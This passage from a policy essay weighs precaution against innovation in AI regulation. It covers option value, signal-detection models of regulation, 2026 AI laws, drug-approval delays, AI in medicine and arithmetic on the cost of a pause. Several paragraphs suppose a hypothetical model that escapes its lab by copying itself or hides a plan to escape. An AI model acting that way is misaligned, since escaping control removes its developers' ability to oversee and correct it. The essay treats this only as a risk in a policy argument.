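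He is right that nobody can estimate the probability from a historical record, but the lack of a record gives him no basis for a low number either. A chain of five steps that are each 60 per cent likely still ends in disaster about 8 per cent of the time, and the steps may not be independent, since a vastly more capable system would find the later ones easier. Castro compares the fear of AI with the fear that the Large Hadron Collider would make a black hole. Physicists could answer that fear by pointing out that cosmic rays had caused more violent collisions for billions of years without harm, but there is no comparable natural experiment for superintelligence.

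ITIF's policy has changed less than its arguments. In *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (2025), ITIF asked for incident monitoring and audits of high-risk systems. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence. ITIF responded in *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation, Competitiveness* (2026) that the benefits were tangible, the most dire risks were speculative, and China would not stop.

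More and ITIF both pictured nervous outsiders holding back confident innovators, which has become less accurate. Castro reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked companies to "pace the frontier", and that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also support slowing down. These executives could be mistaken, and a slowdown might benefit companies that are already ahead. Still, it's hard to dismiss their view as the kind of popular emotion that More wanted to keep out of decisions.

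### Learning by using

More's other argument for the freedom to innovate is that people learn by acting as well as by planning. The writer Kevin Kelly develops it in *The Pro-Actionary Principle* (The Technium). Early tests of a technology reveal only its direct effects. The first motorists worried about exploding engines and failing brakes. Polluted air, traffic jams and long commutes appeared only once millions of people drove, so no laboratory test could have revealed them. Kelly concludes that nobody can ever prove a technology safe. He argues that people should try it, keep testing it for as long as it exists, compensate anyone it harms and move it to a better use if the first one turns out badly.

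If Kelly is right, a rule that keeps the cancer model off the market until the company has proved it safe will keep it off for ever. Castro adds that more capable AI models can help researchers find security flaws, test safeguards and study how other models work. Holding AI back may therefore also hold back the tools for making it safe.

People can learn by trial and error only if they survive their errors. They could make cars safer after crashes because each crash killed only a few people. Kelly assumes that errors will be similarly survivable when he demands quick compensation. Encode AI, writing about Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding security flaws, warns that waiting for harm could mean waiting for a catastrophe that is hard to mitigate. Yudkowsky takes the extreme position that humanity gets no second attempt.

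The reply limits what Kelly's argument can support but does not refute it, because most of what can go wrong with AI is survivable. The effects Kelly describes depend on how many people use a technology, not on how powerful the next version is. Even if developers stopped making models more capable tomorrow, people would keep learning from the ones they have. The Institute for Progress builds on a similar distinction. It proposes thresholds for automated AI research, in which AI systems improve AI. When a developer crosses one, incentives would shift its computing power and staff from the dangerous work to safety research or to spreading existing AI.

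Castro's point about tools is harder to answer because it concerns models that nobody has built yet. It holds if the better tools arrive before the dangers they are meant to control. But the model best able to examine other models for hidden flaws may also be the first with dangerous flaws. Its makers would then be relying on it before they could check it.

There are also ways to learn before general release. Encode AI reports Helen Toner's suggestion that regulators could see a model early as advisers, with no power to veto it. The American cybersecurity agency could then have used Mythos to prepare the country's defences. Early access would not help if the danger arose inside the company before anyone outside saw the model.

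### Paying to keep an option open

In 2005 Sunstein proposed a more limited kind of precaution. If a harm would be irreversible and regulators may know more later, it is worth paying something now to keep the ability to prevent it, much as investors pay for options. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher had used the idea in 1974 to discuss building on wilderness, which a government can postpone but not undo.

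Suppose that releasing the cancer model now would bring a gain of 10 if the model is safe, and that there is a 10 per cent chance it will escape and cause a loss of 100. The expected value of release is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, so the government would do better to ban the model and get 0. It could also delay the release for a year of tests, which would reduce the possible gain from 10 to 8 because some patients would go without treatment in the meantime.

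- If the tests show for certain whether the model is dangerous, the government releases it only if it is safe. The plan is worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2.
- If the tests show nothing, releasing the model a year late is worth 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 100 = −2.8. The government would abandon it, so the delay is worth nothing.

Real tests fall somewhere in between. If a test never raises a false alarm but misses some dangerous models, the delay in this example is worthwhile once the test catches more than 28 per cent of them. If the possible loss is 10,000 instead of 100, the test has to catch more than 99 per cent before a release makes sense. If the loss is infinite, which is how Jonas thought of extinction, no test that could miss a dangerous model would be good enough.

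So the case for a pause depends on what people will do with the time. Henriques wants a halt until there are enough data to set the bad forecasts aside, but somebody has to produce those data. A halt that also stopped safety research would be like the useless tests in the example. Kelly would add that no amount of testing shows what happens when a hundred million people use a model. That is true, but the danger that matters most to Jonas is a system its makers can't control, and tests might catch that earlier.

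Governments could also keep their options open without delaying AI development. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) recommend that governments avoid heavy regulation for now and build the capacity to regulate well later. Governments would collect information from developers, protect whistleblowers, learn to test models before release and write definitions that officials can update quickly. The cost would fall mainly on taxpayers. Winter and Bullock expect this approach to have a negligible effect on innovation, and they warn that if governments wait for unmistakable evidence, it will probably be too late to act usefully.

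This seems worth doing on almost any view of AI, but a well-staffed agency preserves the option of passing a good law, which is worth little if a dangerous model has already escaped. The delay in Sunstein's argument preserves a different option, that of preventing the escape. Winter and Bullock also assume that the benefits of advanced AI will probably outweigh its risks, which someone who shares Yudkowsky's forecast has no reason to accept.

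### Counting both kinds of mistake

Kim Kaivanto, an economist at Lancaster University, thinks the two camps can share a method. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) considers only the weak form of each principle. Under the weak innovation principle, his counterpart to the weak precautionary principle, regulators should take full account of how a restriction affects innovation. Neither weak form assigns a burden of proof. Kaivanto argues that under both, officials should weigh the harm from two mistakes, blocking a harmless technology and allowing a harmful one.

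He borrows a model from signal detection theory, which researchers use to study how people should act on unreliable evidence. A regulator sees some evidence of danger and blocks the technology if the evidence is stronger than a chosen threshold. Where she should set the threshold depends on a ratio:

(chance that it is harmless × cost of wrongly blocking it) ÷ (chance that it is harmful × cost of wrongly allowing it)

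She should block the technology if the ratio is very small and allow it if the ratio is very large, in both cases without waiting for better evidence. Kaivanto compares these cases to red and green traffic lights. Between them is an amber zone, where she should wait and monitor. The width of this zone depends on how well science can tell harmful technologies from harmless ones.

With the numbers used above for the cancer model, the ratio is (0.9 × 10) ÷ (0.1 × 100) = 0.9. The table applies Kaivanto's formula to that case and to one with a possible loss of 10,000, using two levels of test accuracy that he plots. A dangerous model looks worse than a harmless one 92 per cent of the time with good tests, but only 56 per cent of the time with poor ones, little better than chance.

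| Possible loss | Tests | Harmless models blocked | Dangerous models blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Good | 17% | 85% |
| 100 | Poor | 67% | 73% |
| 10,000 | Good | 91% | 99.96% |
| 10,000 | Poor | Practically all | Practically all |

When the possible loss is 100, better tests let through far more harmless models and stop more dangerous ones. When tests are poor, the regulator's decision depends almost entirely on the ratio. Kaivanto uses this to explain why people who distrust the science become polarised. One group thinks the ratio is below 1 and wants to shut AI down, while the other thinks it is above 1 and wants every restriction removed.

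The model also handles Sunstein's objection that precautions create their own risks, because the regulator has to name a specific measure and include its side effects in the costs. Kaivanto's example is the ban on CFCs, the gases that damaged the ozone layer. Some of the substitutes turned out to be toxic to laboratory animals, and others may have added to global warming.

Kaivanto reconciles the weak versions of the principles, which were already close, but most people who disagree about AI hold stronger versions. His model assumes finite costs, so it cannot account for Jonas's infinite loss. He also classes ITIF's innovation principle as "super-strong", the opposite extreme from a rule that bans whatever nobody has proved safe. That is a little harsh, since ITIF accepts precaution for nuclear power and some regulation elsewhere. And if officials cannot estimate the ratio even roughly, they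 still need a default rule, so the question of who bears the burden of proof returns.

As a practical measure, he suggests the regulatory sandbox, in which a company tries out a product for a limited time and on a limited scale while the regulator watches. The limits keep the possible losses small enough for waiting and monitoring to make sense. Since 2024 Britain's medicines regulator has run one, called AI Airlock, for AI medical devices. Kaivanto thinks sandboxes can work for particular uses of a general-purpose model but not for the model itself. Although a hospital can limit a trial to a few wards, nobody can contain a model that has copied itself elsewhere.

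### Who has to prove what under current law

Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) describes the initial legal default as the crucial issue in AI policy. Legislators have not agreed on what that default should be.

Montana has come closest to enacting More's rule. Under Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025), government may restrict the lawful use of computing resources only where this is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* identifies this as strict scrutiny, the toughest test American courts apply. Preventing a catastrophe would surely count as a compelling interest, but the government would have difficulty demonstrating that a particular restriction was necessary, because the evidence about AI is so disputed.

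The federal government has moved the other way. In March 2026 the White House published a policy framework that ICLE (2026), a centre for law and economics, praised for its "focus on harms rather than speculative risks". In June an executive order set up the first federal review of the most advanced models, on a voluntary basis (Liu, 2026). On 12 June the government issued an export-control directive against Anthropic's model Fable 5. Anthropic had to withdraw its two most advanced models and could restore them only on 1 July, according to an October 2026 Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* cites the directive as a sign of opaque and ad hoc oversight.

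The directive resembles the injunction More complained about, since the restriction came first and the argument afterwards. It was also short and easy to reverse, as someone who wanted to keep options open would prefer. But the time gained by such an order is useful only if officials learn something while it lasts, and outsiders cannot easily judge whether they did. The government reportedly finished its voluntary framework in August and kept the text secret. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), an article from the Center for American Progress, calls the framework voluntary "in name only". In early November The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about it. Third Way would replace the framework with compulsory vetting and bar the release of any model that failed.

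California and New York require large AI developers to disclose information, without making them prove that a model is safe or making the state prove that it is dangerous. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes developers publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and allows 72 hours, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Lawfare notes that both laws apply from $500 million in annual revenue, though startups dispute that this spares them the cost of compliance. The reports may later help a developer or the state make its case. Congress could still override such laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the proposed Great American AI Act the best federal framework for AI safety so far, but thinks that as written it would do more harm than good because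 it overrides so much state law.

The European Union's AI Act puts more of the burden on companies. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents, though Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes the scope of this duty as legally uncertain. Providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must show that their systems meet the Act's requirements before selling them. The Act also provides for sandboxes, where a company can test a system and use a successful result as evidence that it complies.

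| Law | Who must show what | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Montana's Right to Compute Act | The government must show that a restriction is necessary | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers must disclose their safety plans and incidents | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers must disclose their safety plans and incidents | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
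| US federal framework | Developers submit models for review, formally by choice | Terms unpublished |
| EU rules on high-risk systems | Providers must show that they meet the requirements | Postponed |

The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI through an amendment that came into force in July 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, in The National Law Review (July 2026), gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI built into products that other European laws already regulate, including medical devices. Until then, the maker of an AI diagnostic device must satisfy the older law on medical devices, but not the AI Act's additional requirements.

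## What delay costs in medicine and science

An extra law on diagnostic devices may protect patients from a bad device, but it can also make them wait longer for a good one. The opportunity cost of delay is the benefit people lose because a technology arrives later than it could have. If a treatment would save 10,000 lives a year and a regulator holds it up for two years, 20,000 people die whom it would have saved, even though everyone who falls ill after that gets the treatment.

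No one has halted AI, so the losses from a halt can't be measured. But governments have delayed medicines and crops for decades, and economists have tried to count the people who went without them.

### Victims without names

Late in 1961, doctors worked out that thousands of babies in West Germany had shortened or missing limbs because their mothers had taken thalidomide, a sedative, early in pregnancy. The children harmed could be identified, and their parents knew which drug was to blame.

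When a patient dies because a drug comes two years late, her death certificate lists only the disease, and her family has probably never heard of the drug. If the company dropped the project because approval looked too expensive, nobody ever learns whether the drug would have worked. Even a successful trial shows only what share of patients the drug would have saved, say one in ten, and can't identify which patients they were.

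An official can therefore expect a public inquiry after approving a harmful drug, but only complaints from the manufacturer after delaying a good one. Anyone who wants to know how much harm a delay caused has to estimate it by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the regulation, and most disputes about delay are about that comparison.

The people Jonas wanted to protect are as hard to identify as the patients harmed by delay, because they haven't been born yet. That difficulty is a reason to count the patients carefully, but not to put them ahead of later generations.

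### The American drug law of 1962

Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide, but very few of them were American. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the drug for the Food and Drug Administration, kept asking the manufacturer for better evidence that it was safe, and the drug never went on general sale in the United States. The disaster in Europe still led Congress to pass the Kefauver–Harris amendments unanimously in 1962. Manufacturers already had to show that a new drug was safe, and the amendments also required them to show that it worked. Kelsey had stopped thalidomide under the old law, so the disaster is a better argument for testing safety than for requiring proof that a drug works.

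In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the effect of the 1962 amendments. From 1951 to 1962, companies had introduced an average of 42 new chemical entities (drugs made from a single chemical that nobody had sold before) a year. From 1963 to 1970 the average was 16. Peltzman tested whether changes in the market could explain the fall by fitting a model to the earlier years. The model predicted about as many new drugs after 1962 as before. He then used what people had been willing to pay for earlier drugs to estimate how much patients would have gained from the missing ones, beyond their price.

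The amendments might still have been worth it if they had kept useless drugs off the market. Peltzman reasoned that doctors stop prescribing a drug once they find it does not work, so a useless drug should lose sales after its first few years. The newer drugs did not hold their sales noticeably better than the older ones, so he concluded that the share of ineffective drugs had not fallen. According to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), an admiring profile, he found that the amendments had doubled the cost of developing a drug and weakened competition, which cost consumers an extra $50 million a year. He put the net cost at $300–400 million a year, from sickness and death that the missing drugs could have prevented.

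Milton Friedman publicised these results in *Newsweek*, but drug policymakers were less impressed. A 1977 essay on the Cato Institute's website describes their "exceedingly chilly reception" of several attempts to judge whether drug approval had become too strict. Economists also argued about the study, beginning with *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (McGuire, Nelson and Spavins, 1975), a comment in the journal that had published the study.

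Peltzman's test for useless drugs seems to me the weakest part. Many patients recover without treatment, so a doctor can prescribe a useless drug for years in good faith. If doctors can't tell which drugs work, we can't use their prescriptions to count the useless ones, and what patients paid is a poor measure of what the missing drugs were worth.

The fall in new drugs is harder to dismiss, but the law may not have caused all of it. Economists later compared American drug companies with British ones, because the American amendments did not govern the British market. Research became less productive in Britain too, though less steeply. Another article from the Cato Institute reports that by 1976 a new drug cost about $24 million to develop, 10 to 20 times as much as in the early 1960s, and took most of a decade instead of a couple of years. Some of that increase would probably have happened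 anyway, as scientists learned to run better trials and the easier discoveries ran out.

So the law probably delayed or prevented some useful medicines, though nobody has settled how many. This matters for Sachs's defence of precaution, which uses the Food and Drug Administration as a model. The burden of proof also affects which medicines companies try to develop, and the agency's approval figures omit those they never attempted.

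### Golden rice

Sunstein used golden rice, which is engineered to supply vitamin A, as an example of a benefit that precaution might forbid. In *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, the agricultural economists Wesseler and Zilberman (2014) estimated how much India had lost by not having it. Scientists had developed the rice by about 2000, but no country had introduced it when the paper appeared.

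Wesseler and Zilberman used a real option model, which treats approval of Golden Rice as an irreversible step that a government may sensibly put off while it waits for information. Researchers normally use such a model to work out from the costs and benefits whether to wait. Wesseler and Zilberman instead started from India's decision to wait and calculated how large the costs of the rice must have seemed to its government to justify it. They got at least $199 million a year for about a decade, which they took as a sign of the opponents' economic power. They also calculated that the delay led to the loss of about 1.4 million life years in India over the same decade.

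The $199 million figure depends on two uncertain assumptions, that the Indian government was weighing costs against benefits and that only its decision held the rice back. The International Rice Research Institute, which was breeding the crop for farmers, reported in 2014 that its leading version yielded less than the local varieties farmers preferred, so farmers might not have grown it widely even with approval. In their note *Golden Rice*, Wesseler and Zilberman (2016) answered several of their critics and kept their main conclusion, that "misguided regulations" had led to the loss of millions of healthy life years and billions of dollars.

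Life years are also easy to confuse with lives. The Scientific American opinion piece *Golden Rice Opponents Should Be Held Accountable for Health Problems* cites the estimate and says the rice had been ready to start saving millions of lives. If a child who dies of vitamin A deficiency loses about sixty years, 1.4 million life years is equivalent to about 23,000 children's deaths in a decade. That is still a terrible loss, and if opposition caused even a quarter of it, the opponents bear a heavy responsibility.

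Neither the drug law nor the controls on golden rice applied Jonas's rule, because sedatives and golden rice don't threaten humanity. These cases show the harm precaution can do when it covers ordinary products. They are a good reason to keep the rule as narrow as Jonas's defenders say it is, and to be wary of any halt in AI broad enough to include hospital software.

### When the disaster does not come

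Delay seems less harmful if most of the warnings behind it were right. The European Environment Agency has published two collections of case studies of early warnings. The first, in 2001, examined whether people could have acted early enough to prevent harm from hazards of the previous century. A collection of ignored warnings makes precaution look wise, so the second, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), also includes a chapter on false alarms, by Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner.

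Hansen and Tickner examined 88 cases in which critics had said that governments regulated a danger that turned out not to exist. They judged only four to be false alarms. One was the American vaccination campaign of 1976 against a swine flu pandemic that never came. The others concerned the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and a maize disease. In many of the remaining cases, the danger was real or scientists were still arguing about it. In others, governments had never acted on the alarm.

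This is good evidence that critics of regulation call things false alarms too readily. It does not show that 84 out of 88 warnings are sound, because the sample includes only cases that critics complained about and leaves out forgotten warnings. Hansen and Tickner also declined to count a case as a false alarm while the science was unsettled, though restrictions still burden people during that time. A count of cases also gives a trivial restriction the same weight as an expensive one, when a single large mistake, in either direction, could outweigh dozens of small ones. The next chapter in the European Environment Agency's report covers one such mistake, lead in petrol, where governments ignored a warning for decades, greatly harming children's health.

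Jonas did not count failed forecasts against the people who made them, because a prophet of doom speaks in order to prevent the doom. If people heed a warning and the disaster does not happen, the warning may have worked. Jonas thought it would be the height of injustice to mock alarmists afterwards because things did not turn out so badly, since having been wrong may be to their credit.

He is right about the injustice, but an alarmist could use the same argument after every disaster that fails to happen. To tell a successful warning from a needless one, we need to know what would have happened if people had ignored it. Sometimes we can find out by comparing countries. West Germany sold thalidomide and the United States did not, so comparing the two shows what Kelsey's caution achieved. In 1976 the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against swine flu, but the pandemic also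 failed to appear in countries that had not vaccinated anyone, so the campaign cannot have been what stopped it.

A worldwide halt in AI would leave no country without a halt for comparison. If humanity were still alive in twenty years, supporters would say that the halt had saved it and opponents would say that the danger had been imaginary, both on the same evidence. The only other way to test the forecast is to examine its steps. Suppose engineers keep the cancer model locked away for five years while they develop much better methods of inspecting it. They might then find that it never had the ability to copy itself out of the laboratory, which would show that part of the warning to be needless, or they might find a plan to escape, which would justify it. This is another reason for a halt to let safety research continue, because without that research nobody would learn whether the patients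 had needed to wait.

### What AI gives patients now

How much people would lose from a halt depends on what AI would otherwise do for them, and the evidence on this has improved a lot in 2026. In October, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of its diagnostic system MAI-DxO, which Microsoft AI presented in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). In MAI-DxO, several AI agents work together like a panel of doctors, questioning a simulated patient, ordering tests and revising their diagnosis as results come in.

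EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that Microsoft's MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83 per cent of 304 difficult cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians working alone got 36 per cent right with textbooks and online references, and 22 per cent without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 per cent and the physicians 47 per cent. A cheaper version of the system still diagnosed 81 per cent of the difficult cases correctly.

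These differences are large, but they are not yet evidence that the system would save lives. Microsoft compared it only with individual generalists, whereas a real hospital would send cases this hard to specialists or teams. The study also has no data on whether any patient would have recovered sooner. An earlier diagnosis can save some patients' lives, but others have conditions with no treatment. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston but has not given a start date.

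OpenAI's protein tests belong to an earlier stage of medicine, the search for a drug. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, which OpenAI published on 24 November 2026, showed that the company's general-purpose models can design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. Many medicines work by attaching to a particular protein in the body. GPT-6.2 designed small proteins to attach to five such targets, and a partner laboratory made and tested 322 of them. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*, reports that 35 attached, about 11 per cent. Eighteen of the 35 were for one target, and only one was for another. The model did better when it redesigned parts of existing antibodies. In one set, 128 of 182 variants still attached to their target, and in another, 179 of 272 did.

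Binding to a target is only a small part of what a medicine has to do. OpenAI published no data on the proteins' potency or toxicity, and it calls the work a proof of concept.

Progress in mathematics reaches its users much faster because a computer can check the result. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

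### From a molecule to a treated patient

Checking a drug takes much longer than a day. The history of rentosertib, the AI-designed drug that has come closest to reaching patients, shows which steps take the time. Insilico Medicine developed it, and it is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs until the patient cannot breathe. Half of patients die within about two to four years of diagnosis, and existing drugs slow the scarring but don't reverse it.

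Insilico used AI to choose the target, a protein called TNIK, and then to design a molecule that blocks it. According to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, the company took about 18 months to go from the target to a candidate ready for final testing before human trials. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI*, a review from October 2026, gives the usual time as three to five years.

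*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, reported the drug's first results in patients. Doctors in China gave 71 patients either a placebo or one of three doses of the drug for twelve weeks, without telling them which. They measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres on the highest daily dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres on the placebo (Insilico Medicine, 2026). The smallest change that matters to patients is around 80 millilitres. This is encouraging, but each group had fewer than twenty patients, and twelve weeks is a short time in a disease that lasts years.

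In July 2026 the company announced a larger trial to test whether the effect lasts. The table combines the trial's planned dates, taken from *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026), with the earlier steps.

| Step | Rentosertib | Can faster AI shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a target and design a molecule | About 18 months, starting at the end of 2019 | Yes, and it already has |
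| Phase I: safety in healthy people | 78 volunteers | Very little |
| Phase IIa: a small trial in patients | 71 patients for 12 weeks | Very little |
| Phase III: recruiting patients | 320 patients at about 50 sites, the last by November 2028 | Perhaps, by finding suitable patients sooner |
| Phase III: treatment and first results | 52 weeks for each patient, results by December 2029 | Not the 52 weeks |
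| Application and approval | March to September 2030 | Perhaps the paperwork |

If everything goes well, rentosertib will reach the market almost eleven years after Insilico picked its target. If an AI had done the first 18 months of work in an afternoon, approval would still not come until spring 2029. Alex Zhavoronkov, the company's chief executive, says AI speeds up early research, but after that "you're moving with the speed of traffic".

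The trial itself makes patients wait. About half the people given this diagnosis today will die before the drug could be approved in September 2030, and some of them might have lived longer with it. Doctors accept this because they don't know whether the drug works, and most promising drugs turn out not to. Almost everyone accepts that patients must sometimes wait for safety's sake, so the dispute about AI is over how long they should wait and for what.

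AI could still speed up medicine without shortening trials. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, so if better models picked candidates that failed less often, the same number of trials would produce more treatments. Insilico already uses AI to predict the results of its trials. Better models might also find early signs of a drug's effect that regulators would accept instead of years of follow-up, but showing that such a sign predicts survival also takes trials.

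### Which benefits would a halt delay?

Existing AI systems would remain available during a halt on training more powerful general models. *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, got its best results with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Both models are older than the best ones now on sale. Hospitals could test and adopt MAI-DxO during a halt, and most of the benefit of AI diagnosis over the next few years may come from adoption. But the same article reports that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models rather than from Microsoft's method of combining them, so a halt would give up whatever the next models would have added.

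Specialised models could also continue under a halt that applied only to general ones. OpenAI's experiment used one specialised model to supply the proteins' building instructions and two others to select which designs to make. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that the specialised model RFdiffusion had a success rate of 19 per cent in its original paper, compared with OpenAI's 11 per cent. The two tests used different targets, so the comparison is rough, but it does not suggest that protein design depends on general models today.

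On a computer benchmark that asks for proteins with particular features, 43.7 per cent of the designs from OpenAI's newest internal model met the requirements, compared with 27.8 per cent of those from RFdiffusion, a specialised model. If general models pull ahead like this in one field after another, as they may before long, a halt to AI development will hold back more research each year. But GPT-6.2 was still far behind specialised models on some tasks, and even OpenAI's best internal model scored 0.38 out of 1 at predicting a protein's shape from its sequence, while a specialised model scored 0.93.

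How much a restriction delays medicine and science therefore depends on how the law defines what it restricts. Yudkowsky's plan would cap the computing power anyone may use for training. A high cap would affect almost no current medical AI, while a low one could stop a university from training a model on protein structures. The European Union's postponed rules would do nearly the opposite of what Jonas's rule requires, because they would add duties for makers of medical devices that cannot endanger humanity but would not stop anyone from training a superintelligence.

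The company's cancer model is the hard case because it is a general system, and the engineers fear the same abilities that make it useful. If a specialised model could do most of the research, the government could ban the general one with little harm to patients, but otherwise patients would suffer from the ban. The only way to find out in advance is to ask which parts of the research need general reasoning and which need only a good model of proteins or cells.

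### Counting a one-year pause

We can make a rough count of the lives a pause would cost, using invented but not unreasonable figures. Suppose that AI will lead to treatments that prevent a million deaths a year, and that 30 per cent of this benefit depends on models that a pause would stop. The rest comes from existing and specialised models. Suppose also that delays in clinical trials absorb half of the lost time. A pause of one year then costs

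1,000,000 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 150,000 lives.

The last assumption needs some explanation, because slow trials absorb a delay in discovery only when drug candidates are already waiting to be tested. If every drug took exactly ten years to get from discovery to approval, one discovered a year later would reach patients a year later. But a company with ten promising molecules and enough money to test two can test those two during the pause. Insilico has named 31 candidates since it began, of which 13 have received permission for human trials and one has reached phase III. There may therefore be a queue, although some of the candidates are simply newer or worse than others.

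On the other side of the count are the 8.2 billion people now alive. If a pause reduces the chance of human extinction by some amount *r*, it saves 8.2 billion × *r* lives on average. It breaks even when

*r* = 150,000 ÷ 8,200,000,000 ≈ 0.000018,

which is about 0.002 percentage points, or one chance in 55,000. The table shows what happens to the result when one assumption changes and the others stay the same.

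| Change | Lives lost in a one-year pause | Break-even cut in extinction risk, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 150,000 | 0.002 |
| Treatments prevent 10 million deaths a year | 1.5 million | 0.02 |
| Only 10% of the benefit depends on paused models | 50,000 | 0.0006 |
| All of the benefit depends on paused models | 500,000 | 0.006 |
| Trials absorb nine tenths of the delay | 30,000 | 0.0004 |
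| Trials absorb none of the delay | 300,000 | 0.004 |
| 10 million deaths, all dependent on paused models, nothing absorbed | 10 million | 0.12 |

Even in the last row, which makes every assumption as unfavourable to a pause as the table allows, the pause would need to reduce the risk by only about an eighth of a percentage point to be justified. For someone who accepts the 10 per cent estimate that Tokson cites, that is about 1/80 of the risk. On the original assumptions, 1/5,500 would be enough. The count leaves out life extension through superintelligence, which could change the result a great deal.

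The count includes only people who are alive now, so it should be acceptable on a person-affecting view, which considers only how an act affects people who exist, not people who might come to exist. If later generations also matter, a pause breaks even at a much smaller reduction in extinction risk. Counting years of life instead of deaths also strengthens the case for a pause. Many of the patients would be old, and a new treatment might give them fifteen more years on average, while extinction would take perhaps forty from the average person. The break-even point then falls to about 0.0007 percentage points. On the other hand, AI would also relieve pain, prevent blindness and make people richer, and a count of deaths leaves out these benefits.

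Castro would object to the calculation's estimate of extinction risk, since he thinks no such estimate has an empirical basis. If the total risk is below one in 55,000, a pause leads to more deaths than it prevents, even if it removes the danger completely. People who believe the risk is that low should oppose the pause, but the arithmetic shows how confident they have to be that AI won't cause extinction.

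A pause also may not reduce the risk at all. If developers stop for a year, learn nothing and then build the same system in the same way, everyone gets an extra year, but the chance of extinction is unchanged and 150,000 patients have died. If the pause lets a careless rival take the lead, the patients still die and the risk goes up. A reduction of 0.002 percentage points is far too small to measure, so officials would have to judge the pause by whether it did something that plausibly makes AI safer, such as giving engineers time to finish a test they would otherwise skip.

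The same calculation applies to each further year of delay. If the first year's work removes most of the danger that waiting can remove, a second year means another 150,000 deaths and may reduce the danger very little. Jonas would have refused to make this calculation, but a government that pauses AI for good reasons still has to decide when to end the pause, and to do that it needs to keep counting the patients who die because of the delay.

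## Bostrom's calculation of how long to wait for superintelligence

The rough count of a one-year pause assumed that each patient saved would live about fifteen more years. A superintelligence might discover how to stop people ageing, and everyone now alive could then gain centuries. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses this possibility as the basis for the most developed argument against long delays. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) calculates when people alive today should want a superintelligence launched. He still thinks that it could kill everyone, the danger he described in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

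Bostrom is replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* renews Yudkowsky's call for a worldwide halt and extends it to research into better algorithms. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has drafted a treaty based on this idea. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit anyone from training a model with more than a trillion trillion operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Inspectors would monitor any cluster larger than 16 top-end chips. People could keep using existing AI, but the halt might last for decades.

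Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty gives up beneficial AI, but they accept this loss because they consider even a 10 per cent chance of extinction unacceptable. Bostrom wants to count that loss. About 170,000 people die every day, so at today's rate almost 1.9 billion would die during a thirty-year ban.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom thinks building superintelligence is more like risky surgery than like Russian roulette, to which its opponents often compare it. A patient with advanced heart disease may have months to live, with a small risk of dying each day. An operation could kill him at once or give him many healthy years. Whether and when he should have it depends on how much risk he can bear and whether a better surgeon will soon be available.

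Bostrom's comparison with a dangerous operation is better than one with Russian roulette, because someone who refuses to play roulette is safe, while people who refuse superintelligence will still die of something. Jonas also allowed a patient to choose a dangerous operation, but he denied that humanity is in the patient's position. He had a point, because humanity is not dying, even though each of its members is. The patient's children also survive a failed operation, but they would not survive a superintelligence that killed everyone.

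The surgery comparison therefore works only if we ask what each person stands to gain or lose. Bostrom does this by adopting a person-affecting view. An impersonal view would also count people who might exist later, and he leaves that analysis for future work.

### The 97 per cent limit

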